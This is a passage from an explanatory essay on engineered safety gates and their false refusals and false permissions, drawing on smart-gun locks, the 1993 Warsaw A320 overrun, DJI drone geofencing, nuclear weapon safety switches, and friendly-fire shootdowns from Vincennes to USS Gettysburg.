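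Under the specification, the lock must not slow the draw or stop an officer firing with either hand, with or without gloves. If the lock malfunctions, it must leave the pistol able to fire. It must also let the officer fire if it detects an attempt to jam it, so a thief could try to unlock the pistol with a jammer. Neither rule necessarily helps when a sensor is working as designed but fails to recognise a wet finger, because the lock cannot detect the error and so doesn't default to letting the pistol fire.

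The Academy's committee thought the right default for a homeowner's gun when the system fails depends on the household. The gun could stay locked if children are around, but an owner who doesn't expect children in the home might prefer it to be able to fire.

### Smart guns on the market

By March 2024, Biofire had said it would begin shipping its pistol, according to Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market*. Its chief executive, Kai Kloepfer, had earlier taken newsletter readers' questions about the pistol's reliability. Emily Post News' *Smart Gun CEO* reports that the company promised to release the failure rate of its biometrics before customers had to pay, but this promise does not show that the rate is low. The Academy's committee cited a rule of thumb among biometrics specialists that nobody should treat such figures as valid until an unbiased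 third party has confirmed them.

Lodestar's LNK9, a 9mm pistol, has a fingerprint sensor in the grip and stores up to 50 prints. If the sensor can't read a dirty finger, the owner can enter a code on a PIN pad instead, but may not have time to do so during an attack.

Police1's *RFID firearms* describes a smart pistol from Free State Firearms that deputies in Real County, Texas, carry when transporting prisoners. It fires only for someone carrying a paired radio token. The sheriff says his office tested it thoroughly and that it "has performed exactly as advertised". However, he and the company both have an interest in the project succeeding, and the article gives no count of draws or refusals. Prisoner transport is a sensible first use because a prisoner may be close enough to grab the gun, but success there would not show that the pistol is ready for every police task.

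New Jersey has passed two laws intended to get smart guns into shops. A 2002 act would have banned the sale of other new handguns three years after the state's attorney general found that smart ones were available at retail. A 2019 act replaced that ban with a commission that sets performance standards and lists the models that meet them. Once a model is listed, dealers have to stock at least one gun from the list. Approval is most useful to buyers if the standards are based on refusals per attempt to unlock, for the same reasons that California's round count is hard to interpret.

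### Why trying again may not help

An owner whose gun doesn't unlock can grip it again, but the next attempt may fail for the same reason. A wet finger is usually still wet a second later, and an owner who forgot the ring that unlocks the gun still won't have it. Three failures in a row are therefore probably more common than the one in 37,000 uses expected if each attempt failed independently 3% of the time.

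Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fingerprint lock rejects a clean finger 1% of the time and a wet one 90% of the time, and that the owner's finger is wet in 2% of uses. The first attempt then fails in about 2.8% of uses. Three failures in a row would happen about once in 69 uses, almost always because the finger was wet, compared with about once in 47,000 if failures were independent. Retrying therefore fixes most random errors but few that have a lasting cause.

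Retrying can make things worse. After three attempts by someone it doesn't recognise, the Intelligun enters a high-security mode, and the registered administrator must complete a sequence of steps to unlock it. An owner with a bloody hand could presumably trigger the same lockout.

A second sensor helps more if it fails for different reasons than the first. A wet hand can block a fingerprint match but doesn't hide the owner's face, so Biofire's combination of fingerprint and face recognition should be more reliable than two fingerprint sensors. However, the failure of a shared battery could still disable both, and letting either match unlock the gun gives a stranger two chances of a false match.

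### Refusals at the range and under attack

A gun could be much less reliable at recognising its owner during an attack than at a firing range, particularly if its lock relies on how someone holds it. At a range, people can take their time, clean their hands and hold the gun as they did when they registered. During an attack, they may snatch it up with the weaker hand or get only a partial grip. In the University of Twente's experiments, participants told the researchers when they had reached the proper firing position, which someone under attack may never reach.

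Greene suggested comparing smart guns with ordinary ones both at target practice and under stress. This would be useful because people under stress also fumble ordinary pistols, and only the additional failures should count against the lock. The Academy's committee recommended test-firing police versions with gloves and with wet, cold, muddy or bloody hands. The 2016 police specification covers gloves, but its environmental tests mostly expose the pistol rather than the hand. For example, three pistols spend a minute in salt water and then 24 hours in a climate chamber, after which testers fire 15 rounds from each, standing and using both hands.

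The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. FN's mildest category was a malfunction that the shooter could clear within ten seconds, but someone facing a knife may not have that long. The National Institute of Justice's *Draft Failure Definitions and Scoring Criteria for the Gun Safety Technology Challenge* (2016) proposed common rules for scoring handgun tests. For a defensive gun, the most useful measure would be the share of first attempts that unlock it within a set time.

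Records of everyday use may not reveal the problem either. If a lock refused once in 1,000 uses at the range but once in five during attacks, and owners practised with it 1,000 times for every attack, its overall refusal rate would be only about 0.12%.

### Is the protection worth the refusals?

The lock's benefits depend on who would otherwise have fired the gun. According to the Academy's report, 72 children aged 14 or under died in firearm accidents in the United States in 2001, and many people who kill themselves use a gun belonging to a relative or friend. A smart gun might prevent some of these deaths, but it can't prevent suicide by its registered owner. The report also put gun thefts at roughly 300,000 a year, slightly more than half of them handguns. A lock could make a stolen gun less useful, although a thief has plenty of time to try to defeat it. These figures are old and don't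 show how much of the problem smart guns would solve.

For police, the main benefit is that a suspect can't fire an officer's own gun. Of the 616 officers killed in the line of duty between 1994 and 2003, 50 were shot with their own guns. Such deaths had fallen from about 15 a year in the 1980s to about five, leaving fewer for a lock to prevent. The report attributes the fall partly to better holsters, body armour and training.

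Suppose a lock had prevented all 50 deaths, officers had needed to fire to save their own lives 5,000 times in the same ten years, and one in five refusals at those moments would have been fatal. The lock would have saved more officers than it killed only if it refused less than 5% of the time. If officers had needed to fire 50,000 times, the limit would be 0.5%. The 5,000, the 50,000 and the one in five are hypothetical, but this rough calculation shows why police can reasonably demand a very low refusal rate.

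The same calculation is harder for homeowners because researchers disagree about how often they use guns in self-defence. Kleck and Gertz (1995), in *Armed Resistance to Crime*, used a telephone survey to estimate about 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year in the United States. Estimates from the federal National Crime Victimization Survey are around 100,000 or fewer. Critics of the higher figure say that when an event is rare, a small share of false reports can account for most of the total. Critics of the lower figure say the federal survey may miss some cases because its interviewers ask about self-defence only after someone reports a crime. Because the estimates differ 25-fold, the refusal rate at which a lock starts to do more harm than good could also vary 25-fold.

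Even a reliable count of defensive uses would overstate the harm from refusals. Showing a gun may scare off an attacker who doesn't know it is locked, so a refusal matters most when the owner needs to shoot.

The comparison also depends on how the owner would store an ordinary gun. A lock box keeps a pistol from children better than a bedside drawer does, but opening it takes time, which amounts to a false refusal if an attacker is already in the room. A smart gun could be quicker to use than a pistol in a lock box. Compared with a loaded gun in a drawer, it could prevent a child from firing but would add a risk of refusal. These effects depend on owners buying smart guns. In a Johns Hopkins survey that Biometric Update cites, 70% of gun owners worried whether the technology would work when needed, and only 18% said they were likely to buy a personalised gun at the additional cost.

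The case for a smart gun is strongest in a home with children where the owner would otherwise leave a loaded gun within reach. It is weaker for police, who often work in the rain or wear gloves and may need to use a colleague's gun. A police department should see refusal rates from independent tests in those conditions before making the lock compulsory.

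## What happens when a machine mistakes where it is?

A gate that depends on a machine's setting relies on a measurable sign that normally accompanies that setting, such as weight on an aircraft's wheels, a drone's satellite position or the acceleration of a falling bomb. The gate makes an error when either the setting or the sign occurs without the other.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

After landing, an airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wings and destroy their lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers direct part of the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying either in flight is dangerous, so the Airbus A320 blocks them until its sensors indicate that it is on the ground.

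On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an A320 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. In Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the investigators list the conditions that the aircraft's logic required:

- The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on the shock absorber of each main landing gear leg, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).
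- The reversers needed both shock absorbers to be compressed, with no alternative.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, needed the wheels on both legs to be turning at more than 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer.

Before the landing, air traffic control warned the pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind over a short distance. They added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and by touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, over the limit of 10. They also banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

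| Seconds after first touchdown | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main wheels touch |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left shock absorber compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully up |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
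| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

Three seconds later the aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died, and 51 of the other 68 people on board had serious injuries.

The sensors were working. The left shock absorber really was uncompressed, because the aircraft was moving so fast that its wings were still holding up much of its weight. The spoilers would have removed that lift and helped put weight on the wheels, but the gate blocked them until the wheels were already carrying enough weight.

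The wheel speed condition was meant to be another way to release the spoilers. The aircraft was moving at more than twice the required 72 knots, so wheels rolling freely on the runway would have met the condition almost at once. But the left wheels were barely pressing on the runway, and a tyre on standing water can slide without turning. The commission thought this had probably been happening from the start. Like a smart gun's second sensor, a second sign of landing helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first, and here a fast landing on a wet runway undermined both.

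Even without the delay, the aircraft might not have stopped in time. At the average deceleration it later achieved, about 2.1 m/s², an aircraft that touches down at 170 knots needs about 1,820 metres to stop, and this one had 2,030 metres left. It would cover the extra 210 metres in less than two and a half seconds at that speed, and the spoilers and reversers take time to deploy. But even if it hadn't stopped in time, it would have reached the end of the runway far more slowly than it did.

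The commission found that the crew's decisions caused the accident, because they continued a landing they could have abandoned. It also named the aircraft's design as a factor that affected their actions. The pilots could not override the lockout, even in an emergency. The commission recommended that Airbus examine whether crews could be allowed to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency when the logic's conditions are not met.

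### What the lockout is there to prevent

An accident two years earlier shows why designers are reluctant to let reversers deploy in the air. On 26 May 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 was climbing away from Bangkok when its left engine's reverser deployed without a command from the pilots. According to *Boeing 767-300ER*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the reversed exhaust disrupted the airflow over the wing, which lost lift. The pilots lost control and the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board.

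Aviation Safety Network reports that an advisory light for a reverser fault came on about five minutes after take-off and that the pilots discussed it for four and a half minutes. Certification rules required the aircraft to remain flyable with a reverser in any position. But SKYbrary's *B763, en-route, North West Thailand, 1991* explains that the pilots would have had to apply full aileron and rudder within four to six seconds, which nobody had trained them to do.

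There is no finding that the Lauda aircraft mistook the air for the ground. According to the official report, quoted in University of Bielefeld's *The Lauda Air B767 Accident*, the deployment was the probable cause of the crash, but investigators could not positively identify what caused the deployment. The accident still shows how bad the result of a false permission could be. Two accidents can't give us the ratio of harms to use in the rule for choosing a threshold, but they suggest that a false permission in the air can be much worse than a delay on the runway.

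The risk of releasing the spoilers in flight limits how far a designer can relax the A320's conditions. A rule that needed only one compressed leg would have released the spoilers at Warsaw nine seconds earlier, because the right leg had already closed its switch. But one faulty switch could then release them in flight. Lowering the required load would also have helped, but something other than a landing could then meet the condition more easily.

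A better option may be to add a signal that depends less on the wheels. The flight recorder shows that the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, stayed within two feet of zero from the moment the right wheels touched. A rule that accepted one compressed leg and a height near zero would have let the spoilers deploy immediately, and a faulty leg switch alone could not have released them at altitude. The altimeter can be wrong too, so engineers would have to check how often it reads zero in the air before relying on it.

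### How a map grounds a drone

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, began building location locks into its products in 2013. Fortune (2015) described how a drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones. If it was in or near one, the app warned the user and the drone would not enter. According to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone inside a zone couldn't take off, and one that reached the border from outside automatically slowed and hovered.

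The lock can fail if the drone's position reading is wrong, for example because someone has faked the satellite signal. But most of the false refusals that DJI describes came from the map. DJI based its zones around airports on an international standard that didn't always match the airspace defined by the FAA, so the lock grounded some drones in places where the FAA allowed them to fly.

Even an accurate map would have caused false refusals, because it shows where pilots need permission but not who has it. In the United States, the automated system LAANC can approve a flight near an airport almost instantly. A pilot with that approval still had to apply to DJI, wait for an employee to review the application and then load an unlocking licence. In *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*, DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, told Hollister that about half of the urban area of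 the United States is in controlled airspace. He said that someone surveying a roof could have the FAA's permission for a certain period and miss it while waiting for DJI. Welsh said that the company tried to process applications within an hour, but DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) describes waits of hours or days.

The delays were most worrying for emergency services. Firefighters often fly in the places that locks are meant to keep drones out of, and they may be helping a neighbouring agency in an area they had no reason to unlock beforehand. DJI had a programme for such organisations, but Wayne Baker, DJI's public safety director, told Hollister that problems still occurred when pilots moved to another area or changed logins. The process was awkward enough that Colorado's Center of Excellence for Advanced Technology Aerial Firefighting published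 a model letter for agencies to send to the company, in *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*.

Neither man could name a case in which a delay had led to death, injury or serious damage. Baker thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some people's chances. This is plausible given how often rescuers use drones, but it is not a measurement. DJI's unlocking records also don't show what share of refusals were mistaken. Welsh described a huge volume of legitimate applications, but people the lock had rightly stopped from flying near an airport would often have had no reason to apply.

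### From locks to warnings

On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing these zones in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show the FAA's data and that former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot sees an alert but can fly anyway. DJI began making the same change in Europe a year earlier and in the rest of the world in November 2025.

Besides the delays, the company's main argument was that regulators hold the pilot responsible for where an aircraft goes. Welsh pointed out that a Cessna doesn't stop its pilot from entering forbidden airspace. The FAA told Popular Science (*New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*) that it does not require manufacturers to install location locks. Instead, it requires most drones to broadcast Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate.

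Welsh also argued that the lock would never have stopped a determined offender, who could disable the GPS or wrap it in foil. The lock therefore shouldn't be relied on against an attacker, but this is a weak reason to remove it, because it was mainly useful for stopping people who didn't know the rules. Welsh acknowledged that it had kept new users out of certain areas. Brendan Schulman, who used to run policy at DJI, made this objection most directly. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that the locks had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was particularly concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

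Remote ID doesn't replace a lock for these pilots, because it helps the authorities find someone who has already taken off. Drones under 250 grams don't have to broadcast, and Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* warns that many older drones probably don't comply. The article therefore advises public safety agencies not to rely on Remote ID alone to detect drones.

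Days before DJI removed the locks, one of its drones, weighing under 250 grams, hit an aircraft that was fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and damaged its wing. The locks were still in place at the time, though critics cited the collision as a reason to keep them. Over the fires, DJI had set only a "self-unlocking" zone, which users could open themselves, because firefighters needed to fly drones there too. Welsh added that a drone receives a temporary restriction only if its owner connects it to the internet. A hard lock might therefore have stopped firefighters with updated drones but not a sightseer who hadn't updated. The collision is better evidence of how poorly locks work when conditions change within hours than of what happens when a manufacturer removes permanent ones.

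DJI says there was no sign of increased risk in Europe after the change there. This is somewhat reassuring, but the change was only about a year old, and DJI has an interest in reporting no increase.

DJI's case is strongest in the large areas of controlled airspace where authorised flights are common. A lock that automatically accepted the FAA's approval could have removed much of the delay there. The case is weaker for a nuclear power station or the White House, where few ordinary users have a reason to fly. Hollister asked why DJI hadn't kept locks at the most sensitive sites. Welsh said that the company had considered it but decided that keeping them would still take responsibility away from the operator, a reason that doesn't address how many dangerous flights the locks prevented.

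### An accidental drop looks like a deliberate one

At Warsaw, the aircraft was on the ground but lacked the signs its logic required. Nuclear bombs have the opposite problem, because a bomb that falls out of a damaged aircraft can show the signs of a deliberate drop.

Early American nuclear weapons avoided this problem because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s, designers began to seal the material inside the weapon, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs safety equipment for US nuclear weapons. Safety then depended on switches that kept electrical energy away from the parts needed for a detonation. Some were "environmental sensing devices", which were supposed to close only when they detected the acceleration or air pressure of an intended flight. Weaver points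 out that such devices can't easily distinguish a deliberate drop from an accidental one.

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. One came down under its parachute. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later wrote that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth was a low-voltage switch set to "safe". On other flights, crews had found such switches in the wrong position because of short circuits or human error.

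Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says that engineers learned from accidents like Goldsboro that sensing the flight was not enough. No sensor can observe intent, so from the late 1960s they added a separate "unique signal" to indicate that a person intended to use the weapon. Damaged wiring is extremely unlikely to reproduce the signal's pattern. The signal doesn't prove that the sender is authorised, and designers treat deliberate unauthorised use as a separate problem.

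### Always and never

American weapon designers at Sandia base their safety switches on the premise that a weapon must always work when needed and never work otherwise, according to Sandia Lab News (2013). They therefore want switches that produce no false refusals or false permissions.

The two demands conflict because every added safety device is another part that could fail during authorised use. When Sandia's engineers pressed for sensing devices on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that an extra switch would make the weapons less reliable. Weaver writes that even in the 1970s and 1980s, safety improvements that the engineers considered urgent could take years or decades to win approval and funding.

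Weapon designers reduced the conflict by applying "always" and "never" to different conditions. In a fire or a crash, which they call an abnormal environment, a weapon has to remain safe but doesn't have to remain usable. They can therefore build it so that severe damage disables it. The A320's designers couldn't do the same, because a fast landing in the rain is when pilots need the spoilers.

Before 1968, officials did not agree on what "never" meant in numbers. Weaver describes an early military study that recommended limiting the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs, but one in 125 for atomic bombs. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a weapon's lifetime. Some agencies estimated the chance of a detonation once an accident had occurred, while others multiplied that by the chance of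 the accident, which gives a much smaller number for the same weapon.

In 1968 Carl Walske, the assistant to the secretary of defense for atomic energy, set the criteria that US weapons still essentially follow. They limit the probability that malfunctioning components cause a premature nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal:

- In normal storage and operation, the limit is one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon.
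- In abnormal environments, it is one in a million for each accident or exposure.

Walske also required the probability of a nuclear detonation to be below one in a million if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash. All of these limits cap the probability of a false permission. The second limit assumes that the accident has already happened, so nobody can meet it by arguing that bombers rarely crash.

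### A number too small to test

The accident record can't show that a weapon meets these limits. Donnell counts 32 US accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. But if weapons detonated in one accident out of 100, or 10,000 times the permitted rate, there would still be about a 72% chance of seeing no detonation in 32 accidents. The record is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the early accidents involved weapons whose nuclear material was kept separate.

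Deliberate tests can't fill the gap either. Donnell explains that they destroy expensive hardware, that the facilities to reproduce some accidents don't exist, and that no number of tests could cover every combination of fire, crushing, impact and stray electricity.

Independent barriers make it easier to show that a failure rate is very low. Suppose that a detonation in an accident requires two barriers to fail, and that each fails in one accident out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in one accident out of a million, and engineers need evidence only for the two one-in-1,000 rates. Sandia's design rules require at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones.

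Multiplying the barriers' failure rates is reliable only if the barriers fail independently. If one accident in 10,000 produced a fire that defeated both barriers together, the true rate would be at least one in 10,000, or 100 times the limit, however well each barrier did in separate tests. At Goldsboro, a single event disabled or activated three mechanisms.

For this reason, the modern design does not rely on multiplication alone. A barrier isolates the parts needed for a detonation from outside energy. A "strong link" is a switch that lets energy through only after it receives the unique signal, and that stays in its safe position if damage makes it fail. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to detonate, designed so that severe conditions permanently ruin it before the barrier gives way. For example, it may depend on a material that melts at a known temperature. Engineers then have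 to show that the weak link will fail before the barrier does, which they can study by testing components and analysing materials, without having to predict every possible fire.

The argument still depends on engineers understanding how those materials behave, and they have been wrong before. Earlier designers assumed that soldered joints would open in an accident and that a short circuit would leave the weapon unable to detonate. When Sandia tested components in the late 1960s, circuit boards melted and connected to the wrong places, and impacts forced switches closed. Independent reviewers now examine each design, and engineers destroy some weapon components in tests during the stockpile's life. These checks can expose a bad assumption about a part, but they can't directly measure a rate of one in a million.

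## Why do air defences fire on friendly and civilian aircraft?

Air defence crews treat the right coded reply from an aircraft as a reason not to fire, and a missing reply as a reason to fire. A broken radio on a friendly aircraft can therefore contribute to a false permission, which here means firing at an aircraft that is no threat. By contrast, a nuclear weapon's strong link blocks the energy for a detonation until it receives the right signal.

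### How an aircraft gets its label

The crew of a warship or missile battery usually can't see the aircraft they are assessing. They and their software combine several kinds of evidence into a label such as "friend", "unknown" or "hostile", which largely determines whether they may fire:

- Radar gives a track, which is the aircraft's position, height, speed and direction over time.
- The track may match the flight profile of a known threat, such as a missile diving towards a radar.
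- In identification friend or foe (IFF), the crew's equipment sends a radio challenge and a transponder on the aircraft automatically replies with a code.
- Flight schedules and air corridors indicate which aircraft should be where.
- Data links such as Link 16, which connects US ships and fighters, let units share what they know about each track.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists five IFF modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. Civilian air traffic controllers also use IFF to track airliners, which reply in Mode 3.

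A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, unless someone has faked or replayed it, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile. A friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed won't send a correct reply, and neither will an airliner, which doesn't have the military codes. The air defence crew's equipment can also fail to send the challenge properly or display the reply.

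Friendly aircraft often far outnumber enemy ones, which makes silence even weaker evidence that a track is an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence department, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, and nine enemy missiles that the Patriot air defence system engaged. If enemies never replied and one friendly flight in 100 also failed to, there would be 410 silent friendly flights and nine silent enemy missiles, so a silent track would be friendly about 98% of the time. A silent track would more likely be an enemy only if fewer than about one friendly flight in 4,600 failed to reply.

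The failure rate of one in 100 is hypothetical. The Board's public summary gives no figure, but it describes Mode 4 as having "performed very poorly". Crews can also consider the flight profile, since a ballistic missile doesn't normally fly like an aircraft. If a missing reply adds so little information, the decision depends mostly on that profile and on what the crew already expects.

### Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

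On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people on board. The airport was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The US force's internal guidance was to label every track that started in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was presumed to be an enemy as soon as the ship's radar detected it.

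The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's recordings to reconstruct what happened next. Within about three minutes, an operator at a separate IFF console picked up a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. But he had set the equipment to listen at the distance of the airport, and this setting doesn't automatically follow a moving aircraft. The reply may have come from a military plane on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far.

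The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that the sailor who checked the flight schedule found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

| Evidence | What the crew believed | What the inquiry established |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode 2, the code of an Iranian F-14 | One stray Mode 2 reply, and a steady civilian reply in Mode 3 |
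| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing from take-off until the missiles hit |
| Route | Three or four miles off the centre of the air corridor, which seemed suspicious | Inside the corridor, which was 20 miles wide |
| Schedule | No airliner due | A scheduled flight, running late |

Speed didn't settle the question either. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400.

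The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had obtained permission to fire once the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. He waited when it reached that distance, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it that would confirm it was a fighter. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. The large displays that Rogers used couldn't show altitude in real time. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, and the missiles killed everyone on board the aircraft.

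The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the aircraft and the decision to fire. Rogers had known of it for about four minutes, and he had less than a minute to decide once it came within about ten miles.

Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely that this report alone was decisive. He also argued that if nobody had called the aircraft an F-14, it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably still have fired.

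The chairman was defending the captain, but his argument, if right, is a serious criticism of the rule. The rule treated the aircraft as an enemy and left very little that could show otherwise. The chairman thought neither a civilian IFF reply nor flying in a corridor proved much, because an attacker could send such a reply and corridors covered more than half of the Gulf. Answering the ship's radio warnings might have helped, and he blamed the airliner's crew for not monitoring the international distress frequency, which carried four of those warnings.

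The radar worked, and the chairman said that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had performed as designed. Permission to fire was wrongly given because the aircraft was initially presumed hostile, a stray IFF reply was attached to the wrong aircraft, and crew members misreported the altitude or didn't check it. Coordination also failed on the Iranian side, since the military had sometimes warned the airport's tower about nearby fighting but didn't that day. After the inquiry, Crist ordered the guidance on tracks from Iran to be corrected.

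The inquiry's timeline is more reliable than its allocation of blame because the timeline comes mostly from recordings. The US military was judging its own officers when it assigned blame, and it had no access to the airliner's flight recorder. The chairman placed the main responsibility on Iran.

### Patriot in the Iraq war

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In the 2003 Iraq war, its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the war, killing three airmen.

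The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's radar showed a track coming directly towards the battery. The battery sent a Mode 4 challenge and got no reply. The software classified the track as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed.

The British board of inquiry faulted the classification rule because its criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to use. A descending Tornado met these criteria. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited, but the US Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system.

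The aircraft also had a fault. Its Mode 4 transponder passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The airmen could use the procedure for flying with a failed transponder only if they knew that theirs had failed. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's reply after take-off and changing the Tornado so that any failure would trigger a warning.

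Poor coordination removed other chances to catch the error. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure in the transponder could have disabled Mode 1 as well.

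The American investigation emphasised the aircraft's part in the accident more than the British one did. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the Tornado's transponder had failed and that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but considered the rules a contributing cause. The British finding is more useful to anyone designing a gate, because another crew following the same rules could make the same error.

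Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a longstanding critic of Patriot, doubted that anyone could be sure the transponder had failed. He said in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) that the battery's data recorder had not been running, so no recording could show that the battery had challenged the Tornado properly. He also asked how software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a missile that flies at about twice the speed of sound. The lack of a reply doesn't explain that mistake, since radar can measure speed without any help from the aircraft.

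On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to his aircraft carrier. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery. He had received a warning that a radar was targeting him and wrongly assumed that it was Iraqi.

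The Army had reason to expect these errors. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades hadn't fully fixed the problem, and operators' training didn't cover it. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

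Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to the war its designers had prepared for. During a heavy missile attack, a track that looks like a missile probably is one, and waiting could be fatal. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged, such a track is much more likely to have been misidentified. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they also had better information than the crew that fired at the Tornado.

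### Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second missed by about 100 feet. Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, an Iran-backed force in Yemen that had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

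The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that Link 16 had worked badly for weeks, according to Air Force Times. That evening it went down for about three hours and came back a little over two hours before the shooting. The IFF system had also failed repeatedly, and the carrier's strike group had done little about it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) lists IFF faults including outdated information on the screen and missing displays for Mode 5, another military mode. It also cites one account of the investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

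Two radars that might have helped were also limited. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar on an E-2D surveillance aircraft had malfunctioned. The returning jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown".

The Tornado's transponder probably didn't reply, whereas Gettysburg's equipment couldn't be relied on to display a reply. The two faults can look the same to the crew. If a working IFF system misses one friend in 100, seeing no reply multiplies the odds that the track is an enemy by 100. If a faulty system misses half of them, silence only doubles the odds. Gettysburg's crew therefore needed to know how well their equipment was working. But the people on watch didn't clearly understand which functions had failed, and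 the investigators found that they had wrongly believed IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

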